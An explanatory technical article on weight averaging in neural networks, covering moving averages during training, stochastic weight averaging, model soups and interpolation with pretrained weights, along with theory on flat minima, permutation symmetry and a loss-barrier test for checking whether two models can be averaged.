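# Averaging neural network weights: moving averages during training and averages of fine-tuned models

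## What averaging weights means, and three ways of doing it

Weight averaging combines several related neural networks into one. A neural network is a fixed chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights (or parameters). To average two networks, a practitioner takes the mean of the first number in each list, then of the second, and so on. The result is a list of the same length, and therefore a working network of the same size. If the networks are closely enough related, the average is often more accurate than any of them and performs better on unfamiliar data.

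### How a network gets its weights

Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Computing the loss over the whole dataset before every adjustment would take far too long. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), instead draws a small random batch of examples, works out from that batch which way each weight should move to lower the loss (the gradient), and moves all the weights a short step that way:

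new θ = old θ − η × g

Here θ is the list of weights, g the gradient on the batch, and η the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Most large models are now trained with refinements of SGD, such as Adam, that draw random batches in the same way but scale the step separately for each weight.

The gradient estimate g is only roughly right because it comes from a small sample. Early in training this hardly matters, since almost any downhill step helps. Later, when the weights are near a low point of the loss, the sampling errors dominate, and the weights jitter around the low point instead of settling into it. Larger steps widen the jitter, so most training runs shrink the learning rate towards the end, which is called learning-rate decay, annealing or cooldown. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) trained its image classifier for 100 epochs (passes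 through the data), starting with a learning rate of 0.045 and multiplying it by 0.94 every second epoch, ending at about 0.002. Averaging the weights is another way to deal with this jitter.

During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals. Large runs produce many of them. For the language model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every 25 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), for a total of roughly a thousand over the full 25 trillion tokens.

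Many practitioners start from a model already pretrained on a large, general dataset rather than from random weights. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. Much of the research on averaging uses CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. CLIP is an image model that OpenAI pretrained on captioned pictures from the web. Two models share an initialisation when their training started from the same weights, as with two fine-tuned copies of CLIP.

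A network can lower its training loss by memorising quirks of the training examples, which doesn't help it on new ones. This is called overfitting, and researchers usually guard against it by judging a model on held-out data that wasn't used in training. If they use held-out data to choose between models, they need a separate, untouched test set to measure the chosen model. For example, in *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set aside about 2% of ImageNet's training images for choosing which models to average, because researchers usually use ImageNet's official validation set as the test set.

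Even good held-out accuracy can be misleading when a model is used on data that differ from its training data, which is called distribution shift. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that fitting a new final layer to ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy there from 76.2% to 85.4%. But its average accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.8% on five related test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and objects in odd settings.

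### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Write θ₁, θ₂, …, θₖ for the weights of k networks. Their average is

θ_avg = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + cₖθₖ

where the coefficients c add up to 1. In a plain average each of them is 1/k. The sum runs position by position, so a weight on one particular connection in one particular layer only ever mixes with the weights on the same connection in the other networks. The architectures must therefore match exactly, with the same layers and the same widths. A matching architecture makes the arithmetic possible, but it does not ensure that the weights at a given position do the same job in each network, and in networks with separate random starts they generally do not.

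The older way to combine models is an ensemble, which runs all k networks on each input and averages their outputs. With f(x, θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, an ensemble computes

(1/k) × [f(x, θ₁) + f(x, θ₂) + … + f(x, θₖ)]

and a plain weight average computes

f(x, (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)/k)

Averaging the weights of two networks generally gives a different result from averaging their outputs, as an ensemble does. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, w and v, and its output for an input x is v × w × x. The network triples its input when w = 1 and v = 3, and also when w = 3 and v = 1, so an ensemble of these two versions triples the input too. Averaging their weights gives w = 2 and v = 2, and the resulting network quadruples the input. The two methods agree when the output depends linearly on the weights. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) point out that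 this is the case when fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer.

Averaging weights is attractive because the result takes no more memory or computation to run than a single model, however many models are averaged. An ensemble of k models has to keep k sets of weights in memory and do k times the computation for every input. For example, the language model in SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 688 billion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at two bytes each. An ensemble of six models of that size would need more than 8 terabytes, and six times the computation for every word it produced.

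Training takes the same compute either way, since the k models have to exist before anyone can combine them. Averaging them adds very little, just one weighted sum over the weights, and keeping a running average during training requires storing only one extra copy of the weights. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues, 2018) puts the extra memory during training at around 10%, because in the networks of that time intermediate results took up most of the memory and the weights took up comparatively little.

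Replacing an ensemble with a single averaged model may lose some accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP on ImageNet with different training settings. The best single copy reached 80.38% accuracy. An average of copies chosen by held-out accuracy reached 81.03%, and an ensemble chosen in a similar way reached 81.90%, so the average achieved a little under half of the ensemble's gain. On distribution-shifted test sets, the average did better than the ensemble, with 50.75% accuracy compared with 49.44%.

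### The three forms

**An average along one training run.** The networks here are successive states of a single model. The commonest version is the exponential moving average (EMA), which the training program updates as it goes:

new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current weights

The decay factor β, a number slightly below 1, is the share of the old average that survives each update. Weights from j updates ago make up (1 − β)βʲ of the average, so older weights count for less. The averaging window, the stretch of training that supplies most of the average, is about 1/(1 − β) updates long. For β = 0.999, the window is the last 1,000 updates, which supply about 63% of the average. A larger β gives the latest weights less influence, but conventions differ between papers. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), a larger decay value gives the latest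 checkpoints more influence.

A checkpoint average does the same job later, from saved files. The version that adds up the latest m checkpoints and divides by m is also called latest weight averaging (LAWA). Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), from Izmailov and colleagues, also weights every checkpoint equally, but it changes the training too. Late in the run, the learning rate stays high or cycles between a high and a low value, so the network's weights keep moving around the good region. The program collects them once per epoch or once per cycle.

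**An average across separately fine-tuned copies.** Several people, or one person with several settings, fine-tune the same pretrained weights θ₀ and end up with θ₁ to θₖ. The average

θ_soup = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ)/k

is a model soup, and the models in it are its ingredients. The copies may differ in learning rate, in the order of the data, in the length of training or in other settings. The usual alternative is to keep the copy that does best on held-out data and throw the others away, so a team that has already run a search over settings has its ingredients for nothing.

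**A mix of a fine-tuned model with its starting point.** This needs only one fine-tuning run. With θ₀ for the pretrained weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones,

θ_mix = (1 − λ) × θ₀ + λ × θ₁

The interpolation coefficient λ runs from 0, which returns the pretrained model, to 1, which returns the fine-tuned one. As the CLIP figures above show, the pretrained model held up better under distribution shift and the fine-tuned one was more accurate on its target. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) proposed this method, which they called WiSE-FT, to combine both strengths in a single network.

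People who work on language models tend to call all of these "merging", a term that also covers more elaborate methods, many of which combine models with different skills.

### A short history

Averaging is older than modern neural networks. In the classical theory of SGD, the best schedule shrinks the steps in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of steps so far, but it performs badly if the constant of proportionality is poorly chosen. David Ruppert in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky in 1992, showed that taking longer steps and averaging all the points visited avoids this problem. The main result, described in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026), is that under suitable conditions, which include a loss with a single minimum, the averaged point has the smallest random error that any such procedure can reach in the long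 run. An average over the whole run also includes early points far from the minimum, so later methods mostly average the recent ones.

Neural network researchers adopted the idea piecemeal. In *Model Merging*, a tutorial at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone trace the use of averaged weights as a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute to a 1996 paper by Joachim Utans. They describe averaging over the end of a run as deep learning folklore, which fits how briefly well-known papers of the 2010s mention it. The 2015 Inception paper reports evaluating its models with a running average of the parameters. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, reports translation results from an average of the last 5 checkpoints for its smaller models and the last 20 for its larger ones. According to *Revisiting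 Checkpoint Averaging for Neural Machine Translation* (2022), the practice became widespread in translation and also spread to speech recognition.

Averaging became a research subject of its own in 2018 with SWA. Izmailov and colleagues reported that training ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for ten more epochs with averaging raised its accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points. In 2022, model soups extended averaging from one training run to many, and one soup set a record of 90.94% on ImageNet.

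By 2025 and 2026 averaging had become routine in language model training, but not universal. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, call merging a mainstream component of language model development. NVIDIA averaged recent checkpoints throughout the main part of its run to better gauge the model's quality, and the base model it chose was an average over 500 billion tokens of training. The team behind the German-English model tried several averages of its last checkpoints, found only small gains, all in German, and kept an ordinary checkpoint as its main base model. *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025) describes EMA as widely adopted for diffusion models, which generate images or text by removing noise step by step, and as less common in the pretraining of ordinary language models.

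### Why it is surprising that this works

Ruppert, Polyak and Juditsky could prove their results because they studied well-behaved losses. The simplest such case is a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl. For any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ and any λ between 0 and 1, a convex loss L satisfies

L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) ≤ (1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)

A mix of two models then never has a higher loss than the same mix of their losses, so it is never worse than the worse model.

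The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the inequality can fail badly. If the two-weight network should output three times its input, the weights w = 1, v = 3 are perfect, and so are w = −1, v = −3. Their average is w = 0, v = 0, which outputs zero for every input. Averaging can also correct errors in the same network. The output is too small with w = 1, v = 2.5 and too large by the same amount with w = 1, v = 3.5, but averaging these weights gives w = 1, v = 3, which is exactly right.

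Real networks have millions or billions of weights and many separate regions of low loss, so an average of two networks may well have high loss. Wortsman and colleagues (2021) note that mixing all the layers of two networks with nothing in common typically gives something no more accurate than random weights. But when they mixed CLIP with a fine-tuned copy of itself, the mixtures stayed accurate all along the line between the two, although this is not guaranteed when the loss is non-convex.

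## Why an average can beat the models it is made from

An averaged network works well when the networks being averaged all lie near the same low point of the loss. Near that point, a smooth loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, so the models' errors partly cancel when their weights are averaged. This follows from algebra, but researchers disagree about why the average often also does better on new data than a single model trained carefully to the bottom of the bowl.

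### The gain near a minimum

Write θ* for the weights at a minimum of the loss and δ = θ − θ* for a model's deviation from it. The loss has no slope at a minimum, so for small deviations only its curvature matters:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how fast the loss rises in each direction. The term ½ δᵀHδ is the excess loss, or how far the loss is above its minimum. For a network with a single weight, H is a number h, and the excess loss is ½hδ².

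Suppose that several models miss the minimum for two reasons. They have an error b in common, and each also has a random error of its own, with mean zero and variance s². The expected excess loss of one model is then

½h(b² + s²)

Averaging k models leaves b unchanged, because every model has it. If the random errors are independent, averaging divides their variance by k, so the expected excess loss of the average is

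½h(b² + s²/k)

With h = 1, b = 1 and s² = 4, a single model has an expected excess loss of 2.5, and an average of four models has 1.0. Each additional model helps less. Averaging sixteen would reduce the loss to about 0.63, and adding more could never reduce it below 0.5, the loss due to the shared error.

The random errors of related models are rarely independent. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, and fine-tuned copies have usually seen the same examples. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k). With ρ = 0.5, the average of four models has an expected excess loss of 1.75, which is only half the reduction that independent errors would give. Adding more such models cannot bring the loss below 1.5, which an average of two models with independent errors would reach. A few dissimilar models can therefore produce a better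 average than many similar ones.

The shared error has several sources. In an average along one training run, the older checkpoints may all lie on the side the run came from, which is why the average lags. The training data is another source, because the weights that minimize the training loss generally don't minimize the loss on new data. All models trained on the same examples share much of this offset.

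### Better than the mean and better than the best

These formulas compare the averaged model with a typical ingredient, which is easy to confuse with a comparison against the best ingredient. Anyone who could deploy the best ingredient instead needs the second, stricter comparison.

An average beats the mean loss of its ingredients whenever the loss is convex. In the quadratic approximation the size of the gain is

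mean loss − loss of the average = (1/2k) × Σ (δᵢ − δ_avg)ᵀH(δᵢ − δ_avg)

where the sum runs over the k models and δ_avg is the deviation of their average. The right-hand side cannot be negative if H is positive semidefinite, which means that the loss doesn't curve downwards in any direction. It grows as the models spread out in directions where the loss is steeply curved.

Convexity alone does not guarantee that an average beats its best ingredient. For example, with h = 1, two checkpoints at distances 1 and 5 from the minimum, on the same side, have excess losses of 0.5 and 12.5, with a mean of 6.5. Their average lies at distance 3 and has an excess loss of 4.5, which is lower than the mean but nine times that of the better checkpoint.

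Li, Ma and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, use the same approximation to explain why averaging checkpoints improved their language models. They conclude that the average beats the mean loss of its ingredients when

Σ δᵢᵀHδⱼ (over all i ≠ j) < (k − 1) × Σ δᵢᵀHδᵢ

They suggest that this holds more easily when the models deviate in opposing directions, which makes the terms on the left negative. But it holds for any positive semidefinite H, because the right side minus the left side equals the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)ᵀH(δᵢ − δⱼ) over all pairs of models, which is never negative. The two sides are equal only if the models don't differ in any direction in which the loss curves. Even the checkpoints at distances 1 and 5 satisfy the condition, since 10 is less than 26. Meeting it is therefore not evidence that the models complement each other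 or that the average will beat the best checkpoint.

Opposing deviations do matter for that. Let A be the excess loss of the better of two models and B that of the worse. Their average beats the better model when

B + δ₁ᵀHδ₂ < 3A

If the deviations are unrelated, the product δ₁ᵀHδ₂ is close to zero, and the average has a lower loss than the better model as long as the worse model's excess loss is less than three times the better one's. If the deviations point in similar directions, the product is positive, and the worse model has to be closer in quality for the average to be an improvement. Two different but equally good models in the same bowl always give an average better than either. It therefore makes sense to average models of similar quality and to test a weaker one on held-out data before adding it.

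Real networks only roughly fit this description. He, Huang and Yuan (2019), in *Asymmetric Valleys*, point out that the Hessian at most trained networks still has many small negative eigenvalues, meaning directions in which the loss curves slightly downwards. Differences between the models in those directions make the averaged model's loss higher than the models' mean loss. The approximation also assumes that all the models surround one minimum, so it fails if a loss barrier separates them.

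In networks with many weights, the best of the averaged models may be hardly better than a typical one. Izmailov and colleagues build on an earlier theoretical result that, under strong simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate behaves like random sampling from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the minimum. With many dimensions, almost all such samples lie at about the same distance from the centre. For example, with a million independent and equally noisy directions, the squared distance typically varies by only about 0.14%. A single checkpoint is therefore very unlikely to land near the minimum, but averaging many checkpoints gives a point closer to it.

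One of their experiments is consistent with this explanation. They trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They kept the learning rate at 0.05 for all 300 epochs and averaged the weights from the end of each epoch, starting at epoch 140. The individual models had an accuracy of about 65%, while the model with the averaged weights reached 81.7%. The same network reached 80.8% when trained with an ordinary decaying learning rate.

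### Comparing the average with an ensemble

An ensemble often does better than its best member, so a weight average that behaves like an ensemble should too. The two behave alike when the models' weights are close together. The network from the previous section has two weights, w and v, and outputs v × w × x. With both weights at 1.9 it multiplies its input by 3.61, and with both at 2.1 by 4.41. An ensemble of these versions multiplies by 4.01 and the weight average by 4.00, a difference of 0.01. If both weights are 1 in one version and 3 in the other, the versions are ten times as far apart. The ensemble then multiplies by 5 and the weight average by 4, so the difference is 1, a hundred times as large.

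Izmailov and colleagues show that this pattern is general. When models are close together, the difference between their weight average and their ensemble shrinks with the square of the distance between them, while the differences between the models' own outputs shrink only in proportion to the distance. They checked this on CIFAR-100 with models from one training run that used a cyclical learning rate. Consecutive models gave the same label to at most 87.3% of test images, but the weight average and the ensemble agreed on 95.3%.

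Wortsman and colleagues (2022) take the comparison from outputs to losses. For a soup of two fine-tuned models mixed with coefficient λ, and an ensemble with the same coefficient, they derive

loss of soup − loss of ensemble ≈ ½λ(1 − λ) × (−C + D)

C is the curvature term, the second derivative of the soup's loss with respect to λ. If the loss is bowl-shaped along the line between the models, C is positive and lowers the soup's loss relative to the ensemble's. If the loss has a hump along that line, C is negative at the top and the ensemble has the lower loss.

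D measures disagreement between the two models, and it always counts in favour of the ensemble. A classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For each input, the difference between the two models' logits is calculated for every class. D is the variance of these differences across classes, weighted by the probability the soup gives each class and averaged over all inputs. It is small if the models agree, and also if the soup is confident, because nearly all the weight then falls on one class and differences in the others barely affect the variance.

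The loss can curve along the line between the models for two reasons. It is a curved function of the scores, which contributes roughly D to C, and the scores themselves may curve as the weights change. Subtracting D from C isolates the second effect, which is the only one that makes a soup differ from an ensemble. If the scores changed in a straight line, C would equal D and the two methods would have the same loss. For a soup to match an ensemble, C must be at least as large as D, so a loss that is merely convex along the line is not enough. With λ = ½, C = 0.8 and D = 0.4, the soup's loss would be 0.05 lower than the ensemble's.

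The derivation assumes that the scores between the models follow a roughly quadratic curve that is close to a straight line. Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of CLIP models, with learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, on ImageNet and five distribution-shifted test sets. They first rescaled the scores so that the soup's confidence matched its accuracy; without this step, the predictions were much worse. When they left out the models trained at 10⁻⁴, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the true differences and mostly had the right sign. The models trained at 10⁻⁴ had moved far from the pretrained weights, where there is no reason to expect the approximation to hold. Ensembles did better than soups at such high learning rates. The two performed about equally at the smallest rates, but neither reached its best performance there.

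### Flat minima and stochastic weight averaging

So far the advantage has come from reducing s², the variance of the random errors. A popular alternative explanation is that averaging finds flatter regions of the loss, where the curvature h is smaller. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Suppose that the loss on new data has the same shape as the training loss, but its minimum is shifted slightly, by b. A model at the training minimum then has a loss on new data that is ½hb² above the lowest possible, and this excess is smaller if h is small.

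An exactly quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so averaging cannot reach a flatter region. The explanation from flatness therefore depends on how real losses differ from a quadratic, and the main evidence for it comes from stochastic weight averaging (SWA).

For most of their networks, Izmailov and colleagues began averaging after about 75% of the normal number of epochs and kept the learning rate constant from then on. If the networks use batch normalisation, the averaged network needs a final pass over the training data to compute the means and standard deviations its layers use to rescale intermediate values. These are normally recorded during training, so the averaged network has none of its own.

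The resulting accuracies on CIFAR-100, in per cent, were as follows.

| Network | Ordinary SGD | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 1.5 times as many epochs | Ensemble from one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 | 74.26 |
| ResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 | 79.84 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 | 82.27 |

Each ensemble contained 6 to 12 networks. The extra epochs in the fourth column do not make the comparison with SGD unfair, because Izmailov and colleagues made the normal training length long enough for SGD to stop improving.

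The SWA weights of a ResNet-164 lay in a flatter region than the SGD weights. Training loss and test error both rose more slowly when moving away from the SWA weights in ten random directions. SGD had reached a slightly lower training loss, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage points higher. Along the straight line between the two solutions, both lay in the same broad region of low training loss, with SWA well inside it and SGD near an edge where the loss rose steeply. The test error curve had a similar shape but was shifted along the line, so the lowest training loss was far from the lowest test error.

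### Asymmetric valleys

He and colleagues explain that last picture by arguing that a minimum is often flat on one side and steep on the other, and that an average ends up on the flat side. Their explanation doesn't assume that SWA and SGD find different minima. They looked for directions in which the loss rises at least twice as fast one way as the other, and found some in every run of three image classifiers on two datasets. In one example, the steep side was 7.5 times as steep as the flat side.

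The first theorem by He and colleagues shows why a model on the flat side of an asymmetric minimum can be expected to do better on new data. Consider a training loss with its minimum at 0 that rises by 1 per unit to the right and by 5 per unit to the left. Suppose the minimum on new data lies one unit to the left or one unit to the right, with equal probability. A model at 0 then has a loss on new data of either 1 or 5, with a mean of 3. A model at 1, on the flat side, has a higher training loss, but its loss on new data is either 0 or 2, with a mean of 1. The theorem depends on the assumption that new data mostly shift the loss sideways, which He and colleagues checked along asymmetric directions. For a ResNet-110, moving the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between it and the training curve from 0.223 to 0.034.

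Their second theorem is about how averaging reaches the flat side. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the same loss moves the weight by 0.5 on the steep side but by only 0.1 on the flat side. The weight leaves the steep side at once and takes about five steps to return. Most of the points SGD visits are therefore on the flat side, and so is their average.

He and colleagues then continued training from SWA solutions using SGD with a small learning rate, which moved the weights towards the bottom of the same valley. On CIFAR-100, the training accuracy of a ResNet-164 rose from 97.5% to 99.1%, while its test accuracy fell from 80.7% to 76.6%. Training accuracy also rose and test accuracy fell for two other networks, but their test accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. The average thus had higher test accuracy than a solution closer to the training minimum.

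Much of the asymmetry seems to come from batch normalisation. In a ResNet-110, averaging only the batch-normalisation parameters, which make up 1.4% of the total, helped more than averaging the same number of other weights, though less than averaging everything. He and colleagues call these results preliminary. *Exploring and Exploiting the Asymmetric Valley of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also finds that batch normalisation and its initial values affect the symmetry, and proposes that the flat side lies in directions whose signs tend to match those of the trained weights. But averaging also helps networks without batch normalisation, so batch normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

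This account applies to fewer cases than the quadratic one. It relies on how much time SGD spends on each side of a valley, so it covers averages taken along one training run but does not directly explain why a soup of separately fine-tuned models works.

### Objections to the flatness explanation

The most basic problem is that common measures of flatness can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, study networks whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number changes the curvature of the loss but not the network's output.

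Suppose the two-weight network is trained to output 3 for an input of 1, with the loss ½(v × w − 3)². At w = 1 and v = 3, the curvature is 9 in the direction of w and 1 in the direction of v. Dividing w by 10 and multiplying v by 10 leaves the output the same for every input, but raises the curvature in the direction of w from 9 to 900. Dinh and colleagues prove that the largest curvature can grow without limit in this way. They also prove that every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat if flatness means the volume of the connected region with nearly the same loss.

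Taking the size of the weights into account avoids the problem. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does this by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, 9 × 1² and 900 × 0.1² both equal 9. Flatness also may not be good in itself. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that both sharp and flat models can generalise perfectly on synthetic tasks, and proposes that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned.

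The rescaling argument weakens the comparison between SWA and SGD less than it weakens general claims about flatness. The SWA and SGD solutions come from the same starting point and lie close together, so neither has been rescaled to look sharp. Still, the argument means that low curvature alone is weak evidence that a model will do well on new data.

In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022), Kaddour, Silva and colleagues tested the link more directly on 42 tasks with images, text and graphs. They compared ordinary training with SWA and with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is designed to find flat regions. At each step, SAM estimates which small change to the weights would raise the loss most, then computes the gradient at the changed weights.

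On CIFAR-100 the results fit the flatness explanation. SWA reduced the largest curvature of a Wide ResNet from 673 to 265 and raised its accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. But on Code2, a task of summarising Python code, SWA left the largest curvature almost unchanged (16.8, compared with 16.7) and still raised the two networks' scores by 0.7 and 0.8 points. SAM reduced the curvature there to 11.3 but raised the scores by only 0.4 and 0.6 points. SWA beat ordinary training on ten of the twelve graph tasks, while SAM did so on only four.

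SWA did poorly on language tasks, improving one result out of ten and making four worse. These results are weak evidence about the pretraining of large language models, where averaging has since become routine, because Kaddour and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained models. In the main comparison, they also averaged the checkpoints of the ordinary run instead of raising the learning rate, so there may have been little noise to remove.

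They also examined a failure case, a network that predicts protein functions. Along the line between the ordinary solution and the SWA solution, the weights with the lowest training loss had no clear relation to the weights with the lowest test loss. In that situation, a more central position in the region of low training loss does not help, whether or not the region is flat.

### Noise removal, and how to tell the explanations apart

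The rival explanation is that averaging mainly does what learning-rate decay does, which is to remove the weights' jitter around a good solution. Flatness may then be a side effect.

Under this explanation, the gain should disappear as the learning rate falls, because weights that no longer move leave nothing to average out. Experiments show this pattern. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, kept an exponential moving average while slowly reducing the learning rate to zero. The average performed much better than the current weights early in training, but about the same at the end. Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that a moving average over a run with a decaying learning rate was about as accurate as ordinary SGD. Li and colleagues saw smaller gains from averaging once the learning rate for their language models was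 very low.

An average can beat a run with a properly decayed learning rate, which noise removal alone does not explain. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that their averages did best before three quarters of the planned epochs, while the learning rate was still fairly high, and then got worse. At its best, the average of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the fully decayed run. A VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation, gained 0.8 points.

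The difference was much larger on a version of CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the training labels were wrong. The average reached 65.2% accuracy at epoch 100, when the learning rate was still about 0.4, but fell to 55.5% by the end, level with ordinary training. By then the network had memorised all the wrong labels. A separate check showed that the low learning rate, not the extra epochs, caused the memorising. The averaged models were also more consistent. Two independent runs on the clean data disagreed on 18.8% of test images with ordinary training and on 11.7% with averaging.

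Morales-Brotons and colleagues infer that the noise of a high learning rate prevents a network from fitting the quirks of its training data. Averaging and decaying the learning rate both remove the resulting jitter in the weights, but decay also lets the network fit those quirks. In the quadratic formula, both methods reduce s², while decay also increases b, the distance from the minimum for new data.

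This could also explain why He and colleagues' networks lost test accuracy when training continued from the SWA solution at a small learning rate. The extra training moved the weights off the flat side of the valley, but it also gave the network a chance to fit its training data more closely, and the experiment can't separate these effects. The results with wrong labels are easier to explain by memorising, and the Code2 results show that an average can help without reducing the largest curvature. But the offset between training loss and test error that Izmailov and colleagues measured is hard to explain by jitter alone.

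Someone with a new model can look for the same signs by training a copy with a decayed learning rate and comparing it with the average on training and held-out data. If the two do equally well on both, noise removal is enough to explain the average's performance, and averaging has mainly avoided the extra training needed for the decay. If the average has a higher training loss but a lower held-out loss, it has avoided some overfitting or landed on the side of a loss valley that generalises better. This second outcome is less likely for a language model that sees most of its training text only once, because it has little chance to memorise individual examples.

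## Checking whether models can be averaged

The formulas for the gain from averaging no longer hold if a ridge of high loss lies between two models. Both models can have excellent accuracy even when such a ridge exists, so a short test is needed to detect it. The test evaluates mixtures of the two models' weights on held-out data.

### Why unrelated networks fail

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, a function that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), the network computes

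f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The first unit is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones. Swapping the units gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and the network still returns x for every input. But averaging the two versions makes all the input and output weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input. A mixture with interpolation coefficient λ outputs (1 − 2λ)²x, which is 0.64x at λ = 0.1 and 0.25x at λ = 0.25.

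Both networks have zero error and use the same two features. Averaging their weights fails because the first unit handles positive inputs in one network and negative inputs in the other. An ensemble would still output x because it averages the networks' outputs, which don't depend on the order of the units.

The same swap is possible in any layer whose activation function φ acts on each unit separately. Let W₁ be the weights into the layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and P a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. Then

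W₂Pᵀ φ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP φ(W₁x) = W₂ φ(W₁x)

so reordering the units and their outgoing weights together changes nothing in the output. This property is known as permutation symmetry. A layer with d units has d! orderings, and Donato Crisostomi's doctoral thesis, *Model Merging: Foundations and Algorithms* (2026), multiplies these numbers over all hidden layers to count the equivalent versions of a network. Ten units already have 3,628,800 orderings, and 512 units have more than 10¹¹⁶⁶. Two networks with separate random starts have practically no chance of ending up with the same one.

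Averaging unrelated weights also weakens the signals inside the network. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) point out in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* that averaging independently trained weights reduces their variance. If the weights of two models are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, their average has half the variance, and a layer's output is about 0.71 times as strong. After ten such layers without normalisation, the signal would be about 1/32 of its usual strength.

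Two sets of weights can behave similarly and still be unsuitable for averaging. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) reports that some layers of a transformer can swap places with little effect on the model's predictions, yet averaging the weights of such layers can change the predictions by orders of magnitude more than swapping does.

Researchers have repeatedly found paths of low loss between separately trained networks, and Yao and colleagues found them for a diffusion model and a small model of images and captions. But these paths are generally curved, so they don't show that the models can be averaged. An average lies on the straight line between two models, where the loss can still be high.

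### The barrier test

The loss barrier measures how high the ridge is. For models θ₁ and θ₂ it is the largest value, over all λ from 0 to 1, of

L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)]

The term in square brackets is the average loss of the two ends, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. The barrier cannot be negative, since the difference is zero at both ends. Two models are linearly connected if the barrier between them is close to zero.

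Some papers, including *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), subtract the plain mean of the two losses instead. This makes no difference if the two models have the same loss. But if their losses are 0.5 and 1.5 and the loss rises steadily from one to the other, the plain mean gives a barrier of 0.5 even though there is no ridge. The weighted version is therefore safer for models of unequal quality.

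In practice the test has five steps:

1. Mix the two sets of weights at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. This gives eleven networks, including the two originals.
2. If the networks use batch normalisation, recompute its stored statistics for every mixture, as for an SWA average. Otherwise the test may show a barrier that comes from outdated statistics.
3. Measure the loss and accuracy of all eleven on the same held-out examples.
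4. At each λ, compare the result with the weighted average of the two ends. The largest rise in loss is the barrier, and the largest dip in accuracy is its counterpart for accuracy.
5. Compare the dip with the sampling noise.

Eleven points are usually enough because the curves tend to be smooth. If the hump is parabolic, points 0.1 apart underestimate its height by at most 1%. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) report in *BUMP* that the highest point is typically near the middle, so testing only the midpoint is a reasonable first check when evaluation takes a lot of compute.

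Sampling noise is easy to overestimate when comparing networks tested on the same examples, because much of the error is common to them and cancels. An accuracy of 80% measured on 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But if only one of a mixture and an original model is right on 5% of those examples, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of only about 0.22 points. For the loss, the tester can take each example's loss under the mixture and subtract the weighted average of its losses under the two original models. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by the square root of the number of examples, is the standard error of their mean.

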